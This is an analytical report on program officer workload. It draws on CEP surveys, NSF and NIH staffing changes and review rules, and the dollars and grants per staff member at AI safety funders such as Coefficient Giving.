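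In the interviews, a few funders mentioned caseload as a factor in staffing, but none called it the most important. Funders more often cited their strategy, their grantees' needs and conditions in their field. Megan Murphy of the Michigan Health Endowment Fund thought the number of grants mattered less than how much they differed. That makes sense, since an officer with forty grants to similar clinics can learn one set of problems, but would have to read much more if the grants were in forty different fields.

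Because CEP chose only funders with high ratings, the study can't show what separates them from funders with low ratings. Not all 15 were happy with their staffing levels, and most of those interviewed were still adjusting them. Several leaders relied on employees to speak up when they had too much work, which is risky for a funder whose staff care a lot about the cause and may be reluctant to complain.

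### How Ford's program officers spent their time

In 2018, after concerns about its program officers' workload, Ford paid CEP to find out how they used their time. The officers spent more than half of it on internal processes, such as developing strategy, processing grants and meeting Ford's other expectations. Mei doesn't say how CEP measured this or how many officers took part.

Ford's caseload was low by then, at 20 active grants per program staff member in the 2017 survey. If its officers worked 45 hours a week, like the median officer in the random sample, the half spent on external work would be about 22 hours, or roughly an hour a week for each grant. The true figure was lower, because external work also includes meeting people Ford doesn't fund.

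Cutting internal work may be a cheaper way than hiring to give each grant more time. By the same arithmetic, if Ford cut internal work from half of an officer's week to a third, each grant could get an hour and a half, as much as it would get if the caseload fell from 20 to 15. Some internal work is necessary, since developing a strategy is part of choosing good grants and someone has to process the payments. But the problem doesn't seem limited to Ford, since two thirds of respondents in the random sample thought they should be spending less time on some of their duties.

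CEP also found that grantees gave better ratings, especially for relationships, to Ford staff who were able to spend more time on external work. Comparing staff within one foundation avoids some of the problems with comparing funders, but it doesn't prove that the extra time caused the better ratings. An officer who is good with people may both seek out more meetings with grantees and get better ratings. Even so, hours spent with grantees may be more useful to track than the number of grants, which doesn't show how officers divide their time.

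### Ratings and the choice of grants

CEP's ratings come from organisations that got the money, and they mostly measure how the funder treated them afterwards. An officer who had time to read only half of the proposals could choose a much worse set of grants and get the same ratings, because the applicants the officer overlooked don't receive the survey. The findings therefore don't show that an AI safety grantmaker could take on 80 grants without any loss of quality.

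Some of CEP's questions come closer to measuring results. For example, it asks grantees to rate the funder's impact on their field, and Packard's average was 6.05 out of 7. But grantees are rating the impact of a programme that pays for their own work. They also rarely know which other projects the funder could have supported with the same money, so even an honest grantee can't say whether the funder chose well.

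Surveying unsuccessful applicants helps a little. CEP offers a separate survey for them, and the Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Grantee and Applicant Perception Report (2022)* summarises results from both grantees and unsuccessful applicants. These applicants can report whether the process was clear and fair, but they have an interest in believing they deserved the grant. At a funder like Packard, the survey would also miss nearly everyone who might have been worth funding, because most people without an invitation never apply.

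Good ratings from grantees can even conflict with good funding decisions. A funder that renews every grant will have happier grantees than one that stops supporting projects that aren't working. In Packard's 2025 survey, some grantees whose funding was ending complained of too little notice and serious disruption. Those are fair criticisms of how Packard ended the grants, but they don't show whether it should have ended them.

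The choice of grants depends heavily on program officers, so the lack of evidence about their choices is more serious. In the random sample, 90% of program officers said their foundation's leaders accepted their funding recommendations often or very often. To find out whether a heavier caseload makes those recommendations worse, a funder could ask a second officer to reassess some rejected proposals without seeing the first decision, then compare the results for officers with light and heavy caseloads. It could also check a few years later what became of the rejected projects. Both tests would be imperfect, but they would include rejected projects, which a survey of grantees cannot do.

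## What happens when the workload per officer changes

CEP's surveys mostly compare funders that chose different caseloads to suit different grants. A change in workload at one funder is better evidence of the effects of workload, if little else changed at the same time. A few small trials at NSF in the 2010s come close to meeting that condition. The staff cuts at NIH and NSF in 2025 and 2026 were a much bigger change, but they coincided with a shutdown, cancelled grants and new ways of paying for grants.

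### Dropping deadlines

NSF suspected that regular deadlines encourage people to submit more proposals. To test this, its Division of Earth Sciences removed the two yearly deadlines from one programme, and proposals fell sharply and stayed low. In spring 2015 the division did the same in four more programmes. The proposal counts come from *National Science Foundation's Merit Review Process* (2017), which also gives the officer numbers for 2016.

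| Programme | 2013 | 2014 | April 2015 to April 2016 | April 2016 to April 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geobiology and geochemistry | 203 | 214 | 83 | 83 |
| Sedimentary geology and palaeontology | 214 | 217 | 119 | 125 |
| Geomorphology and land use | 157 | 137 | 68 | 62 |
| Hydrology | 261 | 237 | 97 | 89 |
| Total | 835 | 805 | 367 | 359 |

Proposals fell by 54% in the first full year without deadlines. The table leaves out the first three months of 2015, when some applicants may have hurried to meet the last deadline. Such a rush could have lowered the first year's total, but probably not the second's. Proposals to NSF as a whole rose slightly between 2014 and 2016, so the drop was not part of a general decline.

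At NSF's average of 97 proposals per officer, these programmes would have needed about eight officers in 2014 and fewer than four afterwards. NSF reports that the success rate rose but doesn't say by how much. If the programmes made as many awards as before, the rate more than doubled.

The published results don't show who stopped applying. Perhaps people no longer sent in half-finished proposals to meet a deadline. But some good researchers may have kept putting off applications that a deadline would have made them finish, in which case the programmes lost proposals worth funding. Comparing review scores from before and after the change would help settle this, but NSF's report doesn't include those scores.

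### Preliminary proposals and yearly deadlines

In January 2012, two divisions of NSF's biology directorate began a three-year trial of preliminary proposals. Applicants sent five pages early in the year, and panels reviewed them. Program officers then invited fewer than half of the applicants to submit a full proposal by late summer. Panels and ad hoc reviewers assessed the full proposals in the autumn, and NSF based its final decisions on those reviews alone.

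How much work this saves depends on how many people apply. Suppose a full proposal runs to 15 pages and reading time is proportional to length. If 100 applicants each submit a five-page proposal and 45 are invited to submit a full one, there are 1,175 pages to read instead of 1,500, a saving of 22%. But a five-page proposal is easier to write, and if that attracted 28% more applicants, the saving would disappear.

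A consultant hired by NSF finished evaluating the trial in spring 2017. NSF's report that August says the biology directorate was analysing the results, but gives no findings on staff workload, funding rates or the quality of review. The published success rates don't show what share of all applicants got a grant, because they count only full proposals. If 11 of those 100 applicants got a grant, the published rate would be 24% rather than 11%.

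The trial also cut the divisions' deadlines from two a year to one, which could explain some of any drop in workload.

A trial in NSF's geography programme suggests that a single annual deadline can help even without preliminary proposals. From autumn 2012 the programme took proposals once a year instead of twice, and officers invited a few rejected applicants with the most promising ideas to revise and resubmit about two months later. The programme kept the system, which according to NSF reduced work for staff, reviewers and applicants, cut the cost of panels and raised the success rate. Deadlines are probably the cheapest thing for a small funder to experiment with, because changing them requires no extra staff.

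### How many program officers left

Neither NIH nor NSF appears to have published how many program officers it lost in 2025 and 2026. The available counts cover all staff, and the NSF counts differ from one another.

The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges for the U.S. National Science Foundation in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a planned 25% staff cut, from 1,735 employees in fiscal 2024 to 1,297 in 2026. In February 2026, NSF's chief management officer reported a 35% drop, which implies a higher starting point, so his figure may include academics on loan, who aren't federal employees. Federal News Network's *Federal science agencies facing a ‘generational loss,’ nonprofit says* (2026) puts the loss at about 33% between September 2024 and February 2026.

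Eos' *After restructuring NSF wants to hire more staff but reduce solicitations* reports that NSF lost only 18.3% of its staff up to October 2025. Many of those who left took a deferred resignation, which put them on paid leave before they formally resigned or retired. They could have stopped handling proposals months before they were removed from the staff count.

Program officers may have left at a higher rate than other staff, because nearly half of them were temporary in 2016 and E&E News' *NSF initiates more layoffs amid major agency shake-up* reports a plan to cut NSF's temporary workforce from 368 people to 70. The table shows the average workload after different losses, assuming NSF started with its 2016 number of officers and still received 40,000 proposals a year, as in 2024.

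| Assumption | Program officers | Proposals per officer |
|---|---|---|
| No losses | 506 | 79 |
| Officers fell by 25% | 380 | 105 |
| Officers fell by 35% | 329 | 122 |
| Temporary officers fell as planned, and no permanent ones left | 311 | 129 |

If 25% of program officers left, the average workload would be only slightly above the 2016 level of 97 proposals per officer, because the number of proposals has fallen since then. If 35% left, it would be about a quarter higher than in 2016. These averages don't account for the extra time an officer may need for each proposal inherited from another field.

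NIH's workforce fell 19%, from around 21,100 in fiscal 2024 to about 17,100, according to KFF Health News, but these totals include laboratory and hospital staff. *Statement of Dr. Elizabeth Ginexi, Ph.D* (Ginexi, 2026) cites an analysis by the journal *Science* that counted 1,112 people with doctorates leaving NIH. Ginexi was an NIH program official for 22 years and left in April 2025. Many program officers have doctorates, but so do NIH's own researchers, so neither figure shows how many program officers left.

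If program officers left at the same rate as other NIH staff, NIH would have about 1,370 of them, down from 1,686 in 2023. Each would have about 41 funded awards, compared with 38.5 before the cuts, though this small increase leaves out grants that NIH paid in full in an earlier year. Applications per officer would have risen much more, from 51 in 2024 to about 71, if NIH now receives around 97,000 a year. So the cuts probably added more to the work of choosing grants than to the work of monitoring them.

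### NSF's review rules of December 2025

NSF responded to its losses partly by lowering the minimum number of reviews per proposal from three to two. The official notice, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), took effect on 8 December. It describes the change as allowing one of the two reviews to be internal, but the sentence it adds to the guide doesn't limit internal reviews to one.

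NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), the staff memo that announced the changes a week earlier, is stricter because it allows an internal review only when the search for outside reviewers fails. The officer in charge of the proposal can write the internal review if they know the subject and have no conflict of interest. Officers could already go below the old minimum, but they had to justify it in writing, which is no longer required.

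The memo lets officers recommend an award without a panel discussion, but the notice doesn't mention this option. Officers could already reject low-scoring proposals without one. Panel members can also no longer ask to discuss a proposal that the officer has set aside.

The rules also let NSF award more money without outside review. The notice raises the limit for urgent projects from $200,000 to $300,000 and the limit for early exploratory work from $300,000 to $400,000. The memo doubles the limit for conferences to $200,000.

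NSF's technology directorate says the aim is to reduce the workload of both staff and reviewers. For an officer with 100 proposals, going from three outside reviews per proposal to two means 100 fewer reviews. At three to five hours each, that saves reviewers 300 to 500 hours. Reviewers accepted 68% of requests in 2016, and at that rate the officer also sends about 147 fewer requests. If each request takes 15 minutes (a guess), that saves the officer about 37 hours.

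If the search falls short for ten of those proposals and the officer reviews them personally, at the same three to five hours each, the reviews take 30 to 50 hours, about what the officer saved on requests. On these numbers, the smaller minimum saves officers time only if they rarely have to write reviews themselves. The memo should also save them some time by asking for shorter panel summaries and discouraging unnecessary negotiation with applicants before an award.

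Officers also have to rely more on their own judgement. When two reviewers disagree and there is no panel, the officer must decide who is right. NSF's biology directorate seems to have recognised this problem. According to FASEB, the directorate requires two external reviews and uses panels to discuss proposals whose scores vary.

NSF had tested a more careful version of this in its programme on perception, action and cognition. Officers recruited 86 researchers who each agreed to write up to three reviews per funding round. Every proposal got at least three reviews before officers decided which to send to a panel. Panel members said they had more time for each proposal and that the reviews were better, and an outside committee found the reviews more consistent. These are opinions, so they don't show that the programme picked better projects, but they are more encouraging than anything available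 for the 2025 rules, which allow the same sorting with fewer reviews and no standing group of reviewers.

NSF wants 75% of applicants to get a decision within six months (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*). It managed 77% in 2016, with more staff and under the old rules. Reaching the target again would show that the new process is fast enough, but not whether the decisions are as good as before.

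### NSF's awards in 2026

By late June 2026, NSF had made about half as many awards as at the same point in fiscal 2025, according to Eos (2026). That was an eighth of the new grants it made in all of fiscal 2025. If the two comparisons count the same kind of award, NSF had made about a quarter of its fiscal 2025 grants by late June 2025. To match the 2025 total, it would have had to make the remaining seven eighths in the little more than three months left in fiscal 2026.

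Losing between a quarter and a third of its staff must have slowed NSF down, but it is hard to say by how much, because three other things would each have reduced the number of awards by June even if nobody had left. The shutdown cancelled review panels and left a backlog. NSF also took money from existing programmes to pay for X-Labs, a new scheme that funds research outside the usual grants. And because NSF prefers standard grants to continuing ones, the same budget pays for fewer new awards.

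### Why NIH made fewer new awards in 2025

The causes are easier to separate in NIH's records, at least for the number of awards. The Congressional Research Service reports that the success rate for research project grants fell from 19% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, while applications rose by 13%. The extra applications alone would have lowered the success rate only to about 17%. The rest of the fall came from NIH making about 23% fewer awards. *The NOFO Graveyard* (Ginexi, 2026) reports a similar fall of 24%, from 7,720 to 5,885, in R01-equivalent grants, NIH's main type of grant for individual research projects.

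Paying more grants in full at the start could account for all of this. Suppose every new grant lasts four years and costs $1 million a year. In 2024 NIH paid about 10% of its competitive research project grants up front, so 100 new grants would have cost $130 million in the first year ($90 million for the 90 paid yearly and $40 million for the other ten). In 2025 the share was 25%, and the same 100 grants would have cost $175 million. With $130 million, NIH could have funded 74 of them, a drop of 26%.

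This assumes that NIH had the same amount of money for new grants in both years, which is only roughly true. But the calculation leaves little for staff losses to explain. The 2026 figures are even stronger evidence. NIH made almost as many competitive awards that year as in 2024, though it presumably still had far fewer program officers. The share paid up front had fallen slightly, and grants already paid in full no longer needed yearly payments, which freed money for new ones. Congress had also capped the amount NIH could commit to up-front awards in 2026 at the 2025 level.

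Up-front payment also explains much of the increase in the average award. A four-year grant paid at once appears in the records as one award four times the size, even though the scientist gets the same total. The higher dollar load per officer in 2026 is therefore partly due to accounting.

Terminated grants had a smaller effect on the totals. NIH made about 7,000 fewer continuation awards in 2026 than in 2024. Even if all 1,392 grants on the government's list of terminations would otherwise have continued, they would account for only a fifth of that drop. Ginexi's testimony gives a figure of at least 5,468 grants, but that includes suspended grants, and NIH later restored thousands. Government Executive (2026) reports that more than 1,000 had not been restored by June 2026.

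For program officers, though, a termination may create more work than it removes. Someone has to deal with the recipient and, if a court restores the grant, restart it and adjust the plans for a project that lost months of work. None of this adds to the number of awards, so an officer could be much busier with the same caseload.

### Why NIH's awards came late

Losing staff would most likely cause delays. WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026) reports that NIH committed its money about 44 days later in fiscal 2025 than in an average year from 2021 to 2024. In July 2026 it was 42 days behind.

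The delay in fiscal 2025 was as long as the one in 2026, and the 43-day shutdown can't have caused the 2025 delay because it began after that fiscal year had ended. GAO found in August 2025 that NIH's parent department had illegally withheld money from the agency, which would have delayed awards regardless of the number of program officers.

Another part of the delay came after NIH staff had finished their work. Jennifer Troyer, who ran grant operations at NIH's genome institute until the end of 2025, told WXXI News that awards she had signed were stopped after the department, the White House or its budget office flagged them. The awards were stuck at a step called Status 19, which used to take minutes. Hiring more program officers wouldn't speed up that step.

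But the new checks also take up program officers' time. HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026) describes software that scans proposals for terms such as "gender" and "vaccination refusal", after which some applicants have to rewrite theirs. Ginexi, a strong critic of the current leadership, says former colleagues spend countless hours defending their grants and advising applicants on which words to avoid. Because the policy leaves officers fewer hours for the rest of their job, its effects are hard to separate from those of staffing.

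Program officers at NIH also have fewer funding notices to work on. By Ginexi's count, the agency published 120 in 2025, down from an average of 724 a year over the previous two. Jon Lorsch, the NIH deputy director in charge of outside grants, argues that fewer notices let program staff concentrate on the science. Ginexi replies that the notices were never the burden. She spent years persuading 11 institutes to support a training programme in data science, which opened in 2019 and has since trained over 100 people. Cutting such notices probably saves time, but officers lose the chance to find a gap in a field and design a programme to fill it.

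One NIH institute warned that it could leave as much as $500 million unspent because it didn't have enough people to process grants, according to a New York Times report cited by HealthDay. This is the most direct evidence of a staffing effect, but the warning was about processing staff in general, and the shortage may have been in grants management rather than among program officers. HealthDay also reports that NIH had made about 1,900 new awards by late March 2026, fewer than half the usual number, and attributes the drop to the shutdown and the text screening as well as the staff losses.

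Comparing institutes could isolate the effect of losing program officers. All of them went through the same shutdown and the same department and White House checks, but they probably didn't all lose the same share of their officers. If the institutes that lost the largest shares also had the longest delays before awards reached Status 19, staffing would be the likely cause. This comparison would require NIH to release officer numbers for each institute and the dates on which awards passed each step.

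NIH's total spending is too crude a measure for this. The agency awarded about as much in 2026 as in 2025, so it eventually awarded most of the delayed money. But even if the institute had left the full $500 million unspent, that would have been only 1.4% of the year's grant spending.

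## AI safety funders: reported dollars, grants and staff

While NIH and NSF were losing staff, AI safety funders were hiring. These funders' giving is growing quickly, but they publish far less than the agencies about applications and active grants, so dollars per staff member is often the only ratio anyone can calculate.

The fullest list of AI safety funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers 13 as of November 2026. Manifund runs a platform for small grants and is one of the 13. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

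### Figures for 13 funders

The table adds two calculations to Manifund's figures: the mean grant in 2025, and expected 2026 giving per FTE. An "e" marks a number that Manifund estimated or extrapolated. A "p" marks a funder that relies on part-time or outside people to choose grants. For funders that work in several fields, Manifund tries to count only the AI safety staff.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Mean grant | Expected in 2026 | Staff (FTE) | 2026 dollars per FTE |
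|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1.8M | $1B | 75 e | $13M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | – | $250M e | 3 | $83M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | – | – | $200M | 18 e | $11M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | – | – | $100M | 11 e | $9M |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | – | $100M | 12 | $8M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $390,000 | $64M | 10 p | $6M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | – | $45M | 2 e, p | $23M |
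| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M e | – | – | $40M | 1 e | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $370,000 | $20M e | 2 e | $10M |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | – | – | $11M e | 1 e | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | – | – | $10M e | 2 e | $5M |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $41,000 | $8M e | 2 e, p | $4M |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $58,000 | $4M e | 1 p | $4M |
| Total | $566M | – | – | $1.85B | 140 | $13M |

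The highest ratios are the least reliable. The OpenAI Foundation's staff count of three includes only people it has named publicly. It calls its team small and is hiring for more than 20 roles, though not all of them are in AI safety. Its $250 million is a guess based on more than $130 million in grants that it was finalising in June, and it hadn't published a list of those grants by November. The $40 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund comes from private communications, while the estimate in Manifund's grants database is $25 million.

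Part-time labour distorts several other rows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's ten staff mostly organise the process, while twelve part-time recommenders evaluated applications for its main 2026 round. If we assume each recommender worked the equivalent of two full-time months, together they added 2 FTE. They recommended $63 million, which is about $5 million per FTE counting both staff and recommenders, or $32 million per FTE counting only recommenders.

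Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a similar process, charges its funders up to 2% to pay evaluators. On $45 million, that would be at most $900,000, or $60,000 for each of its 15 evaluators. If a full-time evaluator costs $200,000 a year, $900,000 would pay for 4.5 FTE, more than twice the staff in the table.

BlueDot, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, made about 1,250 grants in ten months, with a mean size of $7,300. One person working 1,800 hours a year would have had 1.2 hours per grant, including time spent on rejected applications. The work therefore probably took more than one FTE, even though the application for most of these grants takes only about 15 minutes.

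### Checking the entries

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected giving in 2026, so its entry matters most. Manifund added up the grants on the public lists of two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. Coefficient has also published totals for parts of its AI work in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and a job posting, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*.

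| What the 2025 total covers | Amount | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Public lists, both funds | $409M | 232 |
| Public list, AI fund only | $324M | 189 |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351M | – |
| Technical AI safety only | $157M | over 200 |
| AI governance and policy team | over $140M | – |

These totals overlap, and Coefficient doesn't explain how. Its security grantmaker, for example, works on the governance team. Coefficient could have given anywhere from $351 million to about $490 million to AI work in 2025, depending on how much of the governance team's money is already in the $351 million. Manifund's figure falls within that range.

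Coefficient's technical safety team alone made over 200 grants, but the public list shows only 189 for the whole AI fund. The list must leave out or combine some grants, so the mean grant of $1.8 million in the first table is probably too high. The technical team's mean grant was under $785,000.

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and recommends grants to them. Its job posting *Business Operations Analyst/Associate* reports a total of more than $70 million for 2025, including nuclear weapons policy. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for one of its funds, reports over $50 million for more than 50 projects across all of Longview's work, or roughly $1 million per project. Manifund's figure of $60 million for Longview's AI safety funding is plausible, but no page breaks down Longview's total by field.

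Longview's 2026 figure of $200 million is a target from early in the year and may be too low. According to the July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the running total for AI on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling that half-year increase of $177 million gives $354 million for the full year, or $20 million per FTE instead of $11 million.

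For the other funders, Manifund quotes or links to their own statements, some of which don't quite match the column headings. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. Astralis said in a job posting that it planned to "mobilize" about $100 million in 2026 and aimed to make $100 million in grants in 2027, so some of the 2026 money may be raised but not yet granted. The Transformative AI Fund's $4 million is mostly left over from its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, and most of that money is being distributed through Lightcone Commons, so it appears twice in the table.

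Data on decision load are almost entirely missing. One exception is grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, which received 581 applications for a $1 million pool and funded 33 of them. That is about 18 applications per award, with an average grant of $30,000. A grantmaker with that mix could read hundreds of proposals a year and still have a very small dollar load.

### How many grantmakers there are

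Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient's AI governance team in early 2026, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He estimated 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles. He called this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. Manifund lists 75 staff at Coefficient alone, which seems impossible to reconcile with 30 to 60 worldwide.

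The counts differ mostly because of how they treat support staff. Coefficient has 217 employees, of whom 119 work on grants, and 43 of those are on AI teams. Manifund reached 75 by adding a share of the people in operations, communications and partnerships. Some of that work is essential to making grants. Open Philanthropy's *Day in the Life* describes a grants associate who works with grantees and outside funders to get the money paid. But that person doesn't choose grants, so Hazell's narrow count would leave them out.

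The dates also differ. In July, Manifund reported that about 30 of Coefficient's 70 grant staff worked on AI, out of a total staff of about 180. By November, 43 of 119 grant staff worked on AI, and the total staff was 217. Grant staff had apparently grown by 49 in four months while total staff grew by only 37, so at least some of the increase must come from counting people differently. July's figure of 30 fits within Hazell's range for March, but if the low end of that range is right, other funders had few staff.

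The November figures are harder to reconcile with a total of 60 or fewer grantmakers. Longview has ten people in its AI programme, so it and Coefficient have 53 between them, and all the other funders could have at most seven. Either the number of grantmakers has now passed 60 or some of the 53 don't investigate grants, and both are likely. Coefficient was hiring grantmakers in the spring and was also recruiting a chief of staff for its AI governance team, which it says is not a grantmaking role.

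The table divides the field's giving by each headcount, and the resulting dollars per head vary by a factor of almost five. Hazell's estimate dates from early 2026, so it can reasonably be paired with either year's giving, but Manifund's total is too recent to use for 2025.

| Who is in the count | Number | 2025 giving per head | Expected 2026 giving per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantmakers, Hazell's low estimate | 30 | $19M | $62M |
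| Grantmakers, Hazell's high estimate | 60 | $9M | $31M |
| With leaders and advisers, low | 70 | $8M | $26M |
| With leaders and advisers, high | 90 | $6M | $21M |
| All AI safety staff in Manifund's table | 140 | – | $13M |

The $62 million figure is almost certainly too high, because it combines the lowest headcount with a year in which funders were hiring. The two largest established funders provide a better estimate for 2026. If Coefficient gives $1 billion, it will give $23 million for each of its 43 AI grant staff. Longview's $200 million target is $20 million for each of the ten people in its AI programme. Both are close to NIH's $21 million per program officer, though NIH's figure is annual and Coefficient's commitments can cover several years.

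### How Coefficient sped up

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Some of the change came from larger grants. Coefficient made most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million, its largest ever in that area, in roughly the first eight months of 2026. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If all three count towards 2026, they make up nearly 30% of the $1 billion.

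Grants also seem to be getting bigger. The public lists show 88 grants so far in 2026, with a mean of $3.3 million, nearly double the 2025 mean. The lists are incomplete and omit Resolution and the large Redwood grant, which would raise the mean further. Without a full count from Coefficient, we can't tell how much of the extra money per grantmaker came from making more decisions, but much of it must have come from larger grants.

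Coefficient has also sped up its grantmaking, through a project that George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate led in spring 2026. Investigations became shorter, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the primary investigator. Coefficient also removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute.

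These changes save time for senior staff as well as the investigator, which matters when one leader has to approve many investigators' grants. They also leave fewer chances for someone to catch a mistake. Coefficient hasn't published any comparison of grants made before and after the changes, and it is too early to judge many of the new ones. It could partly test the effect by having a second person reinvestigate a random sample of the fast approvals at the old length.

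The technical AI safety team had already tried a quicker process in 2025, when it published a detailed request for proposals (RFP) and changed how it approved the resulting grants. Coefficient Giving reports that the team's giving rose from $46 million to $157 million. Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, wrote that the team had three grant investigators near the end of that year. That comes to about $52 million and at least 67 new grants per investigator.

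By comparison, an NIH program officer makes nine or ten new awards a year, and an NSF officer made about 23 in 2016. The technical team's workload is remarkable if three people did all the work, but they may have had help, since Coefficient's capacity-building team often assists other teams with grants. However, Mendel says the team tripled in size over the year, so the average number of investigators was probably below three, which would make the workload per person higher. Mendel thinks the average quality of the grants stayed about the same while their number tripled, but that is the team's own assessment.

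Giving more money doesn't always take more work per dollar. In March 2026, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff would have to choose between expanding existing grantees and helping to create new ones. He wrote that new organisations take far more labour per dollar at first. Six months later, Coefficient was on course to nearly triple its commitments. Large renewals for Redwood and Epoch presumably helped, since staff already knew both well. But the largest grant went to Resolution, which is new, so committing money to a new organisation isn't always slow, especially if a well-known researcher leads it.

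Coefficient Giving also claims to give more money and make more grants per employee than most philanthropies of its size. It says the few large funders that move much more per employee tend to do more regranting. The claim about money fits the available figures. Coefficient gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, which would be at least $5.6 million per employee with the 180 staff it had in mid-2026, compared with $3.3 million at Gates. The published chart doesn't name the other funders, so outsiders can't check which ones it includes.

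### What a new hire might move

In May 2026, Coefficient's AI teams told potential applicants that a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. In its job posting for the same hiring round, Coefficient gave a lower figure, an average of more than $10 million a year per grantmaker, but added that many move far more in their first year, for example over $50 million.

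The two averages may describe different years. With about 30 AI grant staff, $351 million in 2025 works out to roughly $12 million per person, which is consistent with the job posting. The posting also covers biosecurity, where Coefficient gave only $65 million in 2025. With 30 to 43 staff, $1 billion in 2026 works out to $23 million to $33 million per person. So $30 million for a new hire is near the top of the plausible average for 2026, and $100 million would be several times that average. Two months earlier, Hazell asked would-be grantmakers to imagine what they could do with $10 million to $30 million in a year.

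How much money a grantmaker "moved" depends on how shared and multi-year grants are counted. Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott together recommended the Redwood grant of more than $70 million. If each counts the full amount, this one grant puts both above $30 million. Splitting the credit equally gives each more than $35 million, or more than $17.5 million a year over the grant's two years. All three figures are reasonable, but only the last can be compared with NIH's annual figure.

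Coefficient made these claims while recruiting, so it had a reason to choose impressive examples. It could easily let readers check the claims by listing every grantmaker hired in 2024 and 2025 (by number, to protect their privacy) and the grants each recommended in their first twelve months. For each grant, it would need to give the amount, the length, the number of investigators and whether it was a renewal. The median would be more useful than the average, because one grant the size of Resolution could raise the average for a whole cohort.

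That list still wouldn't show how much money moved because of the new hire. Coefficient told applicants that if it hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually sits in an account for another year, though critics dispute that it needs so many staff to spend it. Mendel supports Coefficient's view from his own experience. Coefficient had no other candidates left when it offered him the job, and a colleague later wrote that its grants in his areas would have been fewer and worse without him. His colleagues aren't neutral, but they are among the few people who saw the grantmaking both with and without him.

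Coefficient could run a better test using its unfilled posts, since it says it routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer people than planned. It could compare the areas where it hired someone with those where it wanted to but didn't, counting new grants a year later and checking whether other staff or funders had covered the gap. This wouldn't be a clean experiment, because Coefficient might leave posts unfilled in the least promising areas. It could also record which strong proposals it set aside for lack of time and whether they got money within a year.

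Coefficient Giving acknowledges that moving money faster would not by itself prove that a grantmaker did well. It expects to keep rejecting many good proposals so that staff can concentrate on its most important bets.

### How grantmakers spend their time

Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient on work other than making grants, such as advising grantees, writing strategy memos, hiring and managing colleagues, introducing people and building relationships with other funders. He noted that other grantmakers' experience might be very different. If his share were typical, Coefficient's $23 million per AI grant staff member would be about $35 million per FTE of grant work.

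The rest of the job divides into passive and active grantmaking. In passive grantmaking, someone sends in a proposal, which the grantmaker can change substantially. According to Hazell, the grantmaker can ask for a different budget, shorten the grant, suggest a new hire or make later payments depend on milestones. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker looks for a gap and gets someone to fill it, for example by writing a plan for a new organisation and pitching it to possible founders.

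Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026) describes two grants that show the difference in practice, both from Chris Bakerlee, who works on biosecurity. ERA, which runs research fellowships, approached him with a plan for a fellowship on AI and biosecurity. He tested the plan's assumptions, checked ERA's track record with colleagues and suggested changes to the programme, which took slightly less than two months in all. The other grant began when he asked a contact whether they had met anyone interesting at an event, and the contact recommended a graduate. After one conversation with the graduate and a couple of reference checks, he proposed several months of funding so the graduate could leave their job and work on biosecurity.

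The active grant seems quicker, but the description leaves out the similar enquiries that led nowhere. Coefficient told applicants in May that strategy work and headhunting take far more staff time per dollar than handling proposals or renewals. It closed its AI governance RFP partly to free up staff for strategy and headhunting.

Coefficient moved in this direction because it receives few good proposals for much of the work it wants to fund. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* gives examples such as policy work in neglected countries, better specifications for how AI models should behave, and software to protect AI development from theft or sabotage.

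Mendel spends most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing RFPs, suggesting research agendas to promising researchers and encouraging applicants to be more ambitious. Jason Gross once asked him for $10,000 to pay for computing time. After several conversations with Gross and his colleague Rajashree Agrawal, Mendel gave them $1 million to try something larger in software verification, and they later founded a company called Theorem. The conversations increased the grant a hundredfold, but whether the extra $990,000 was well spent depends on how much Theorem contributes to safety, which can't be judged from its fundraising success.

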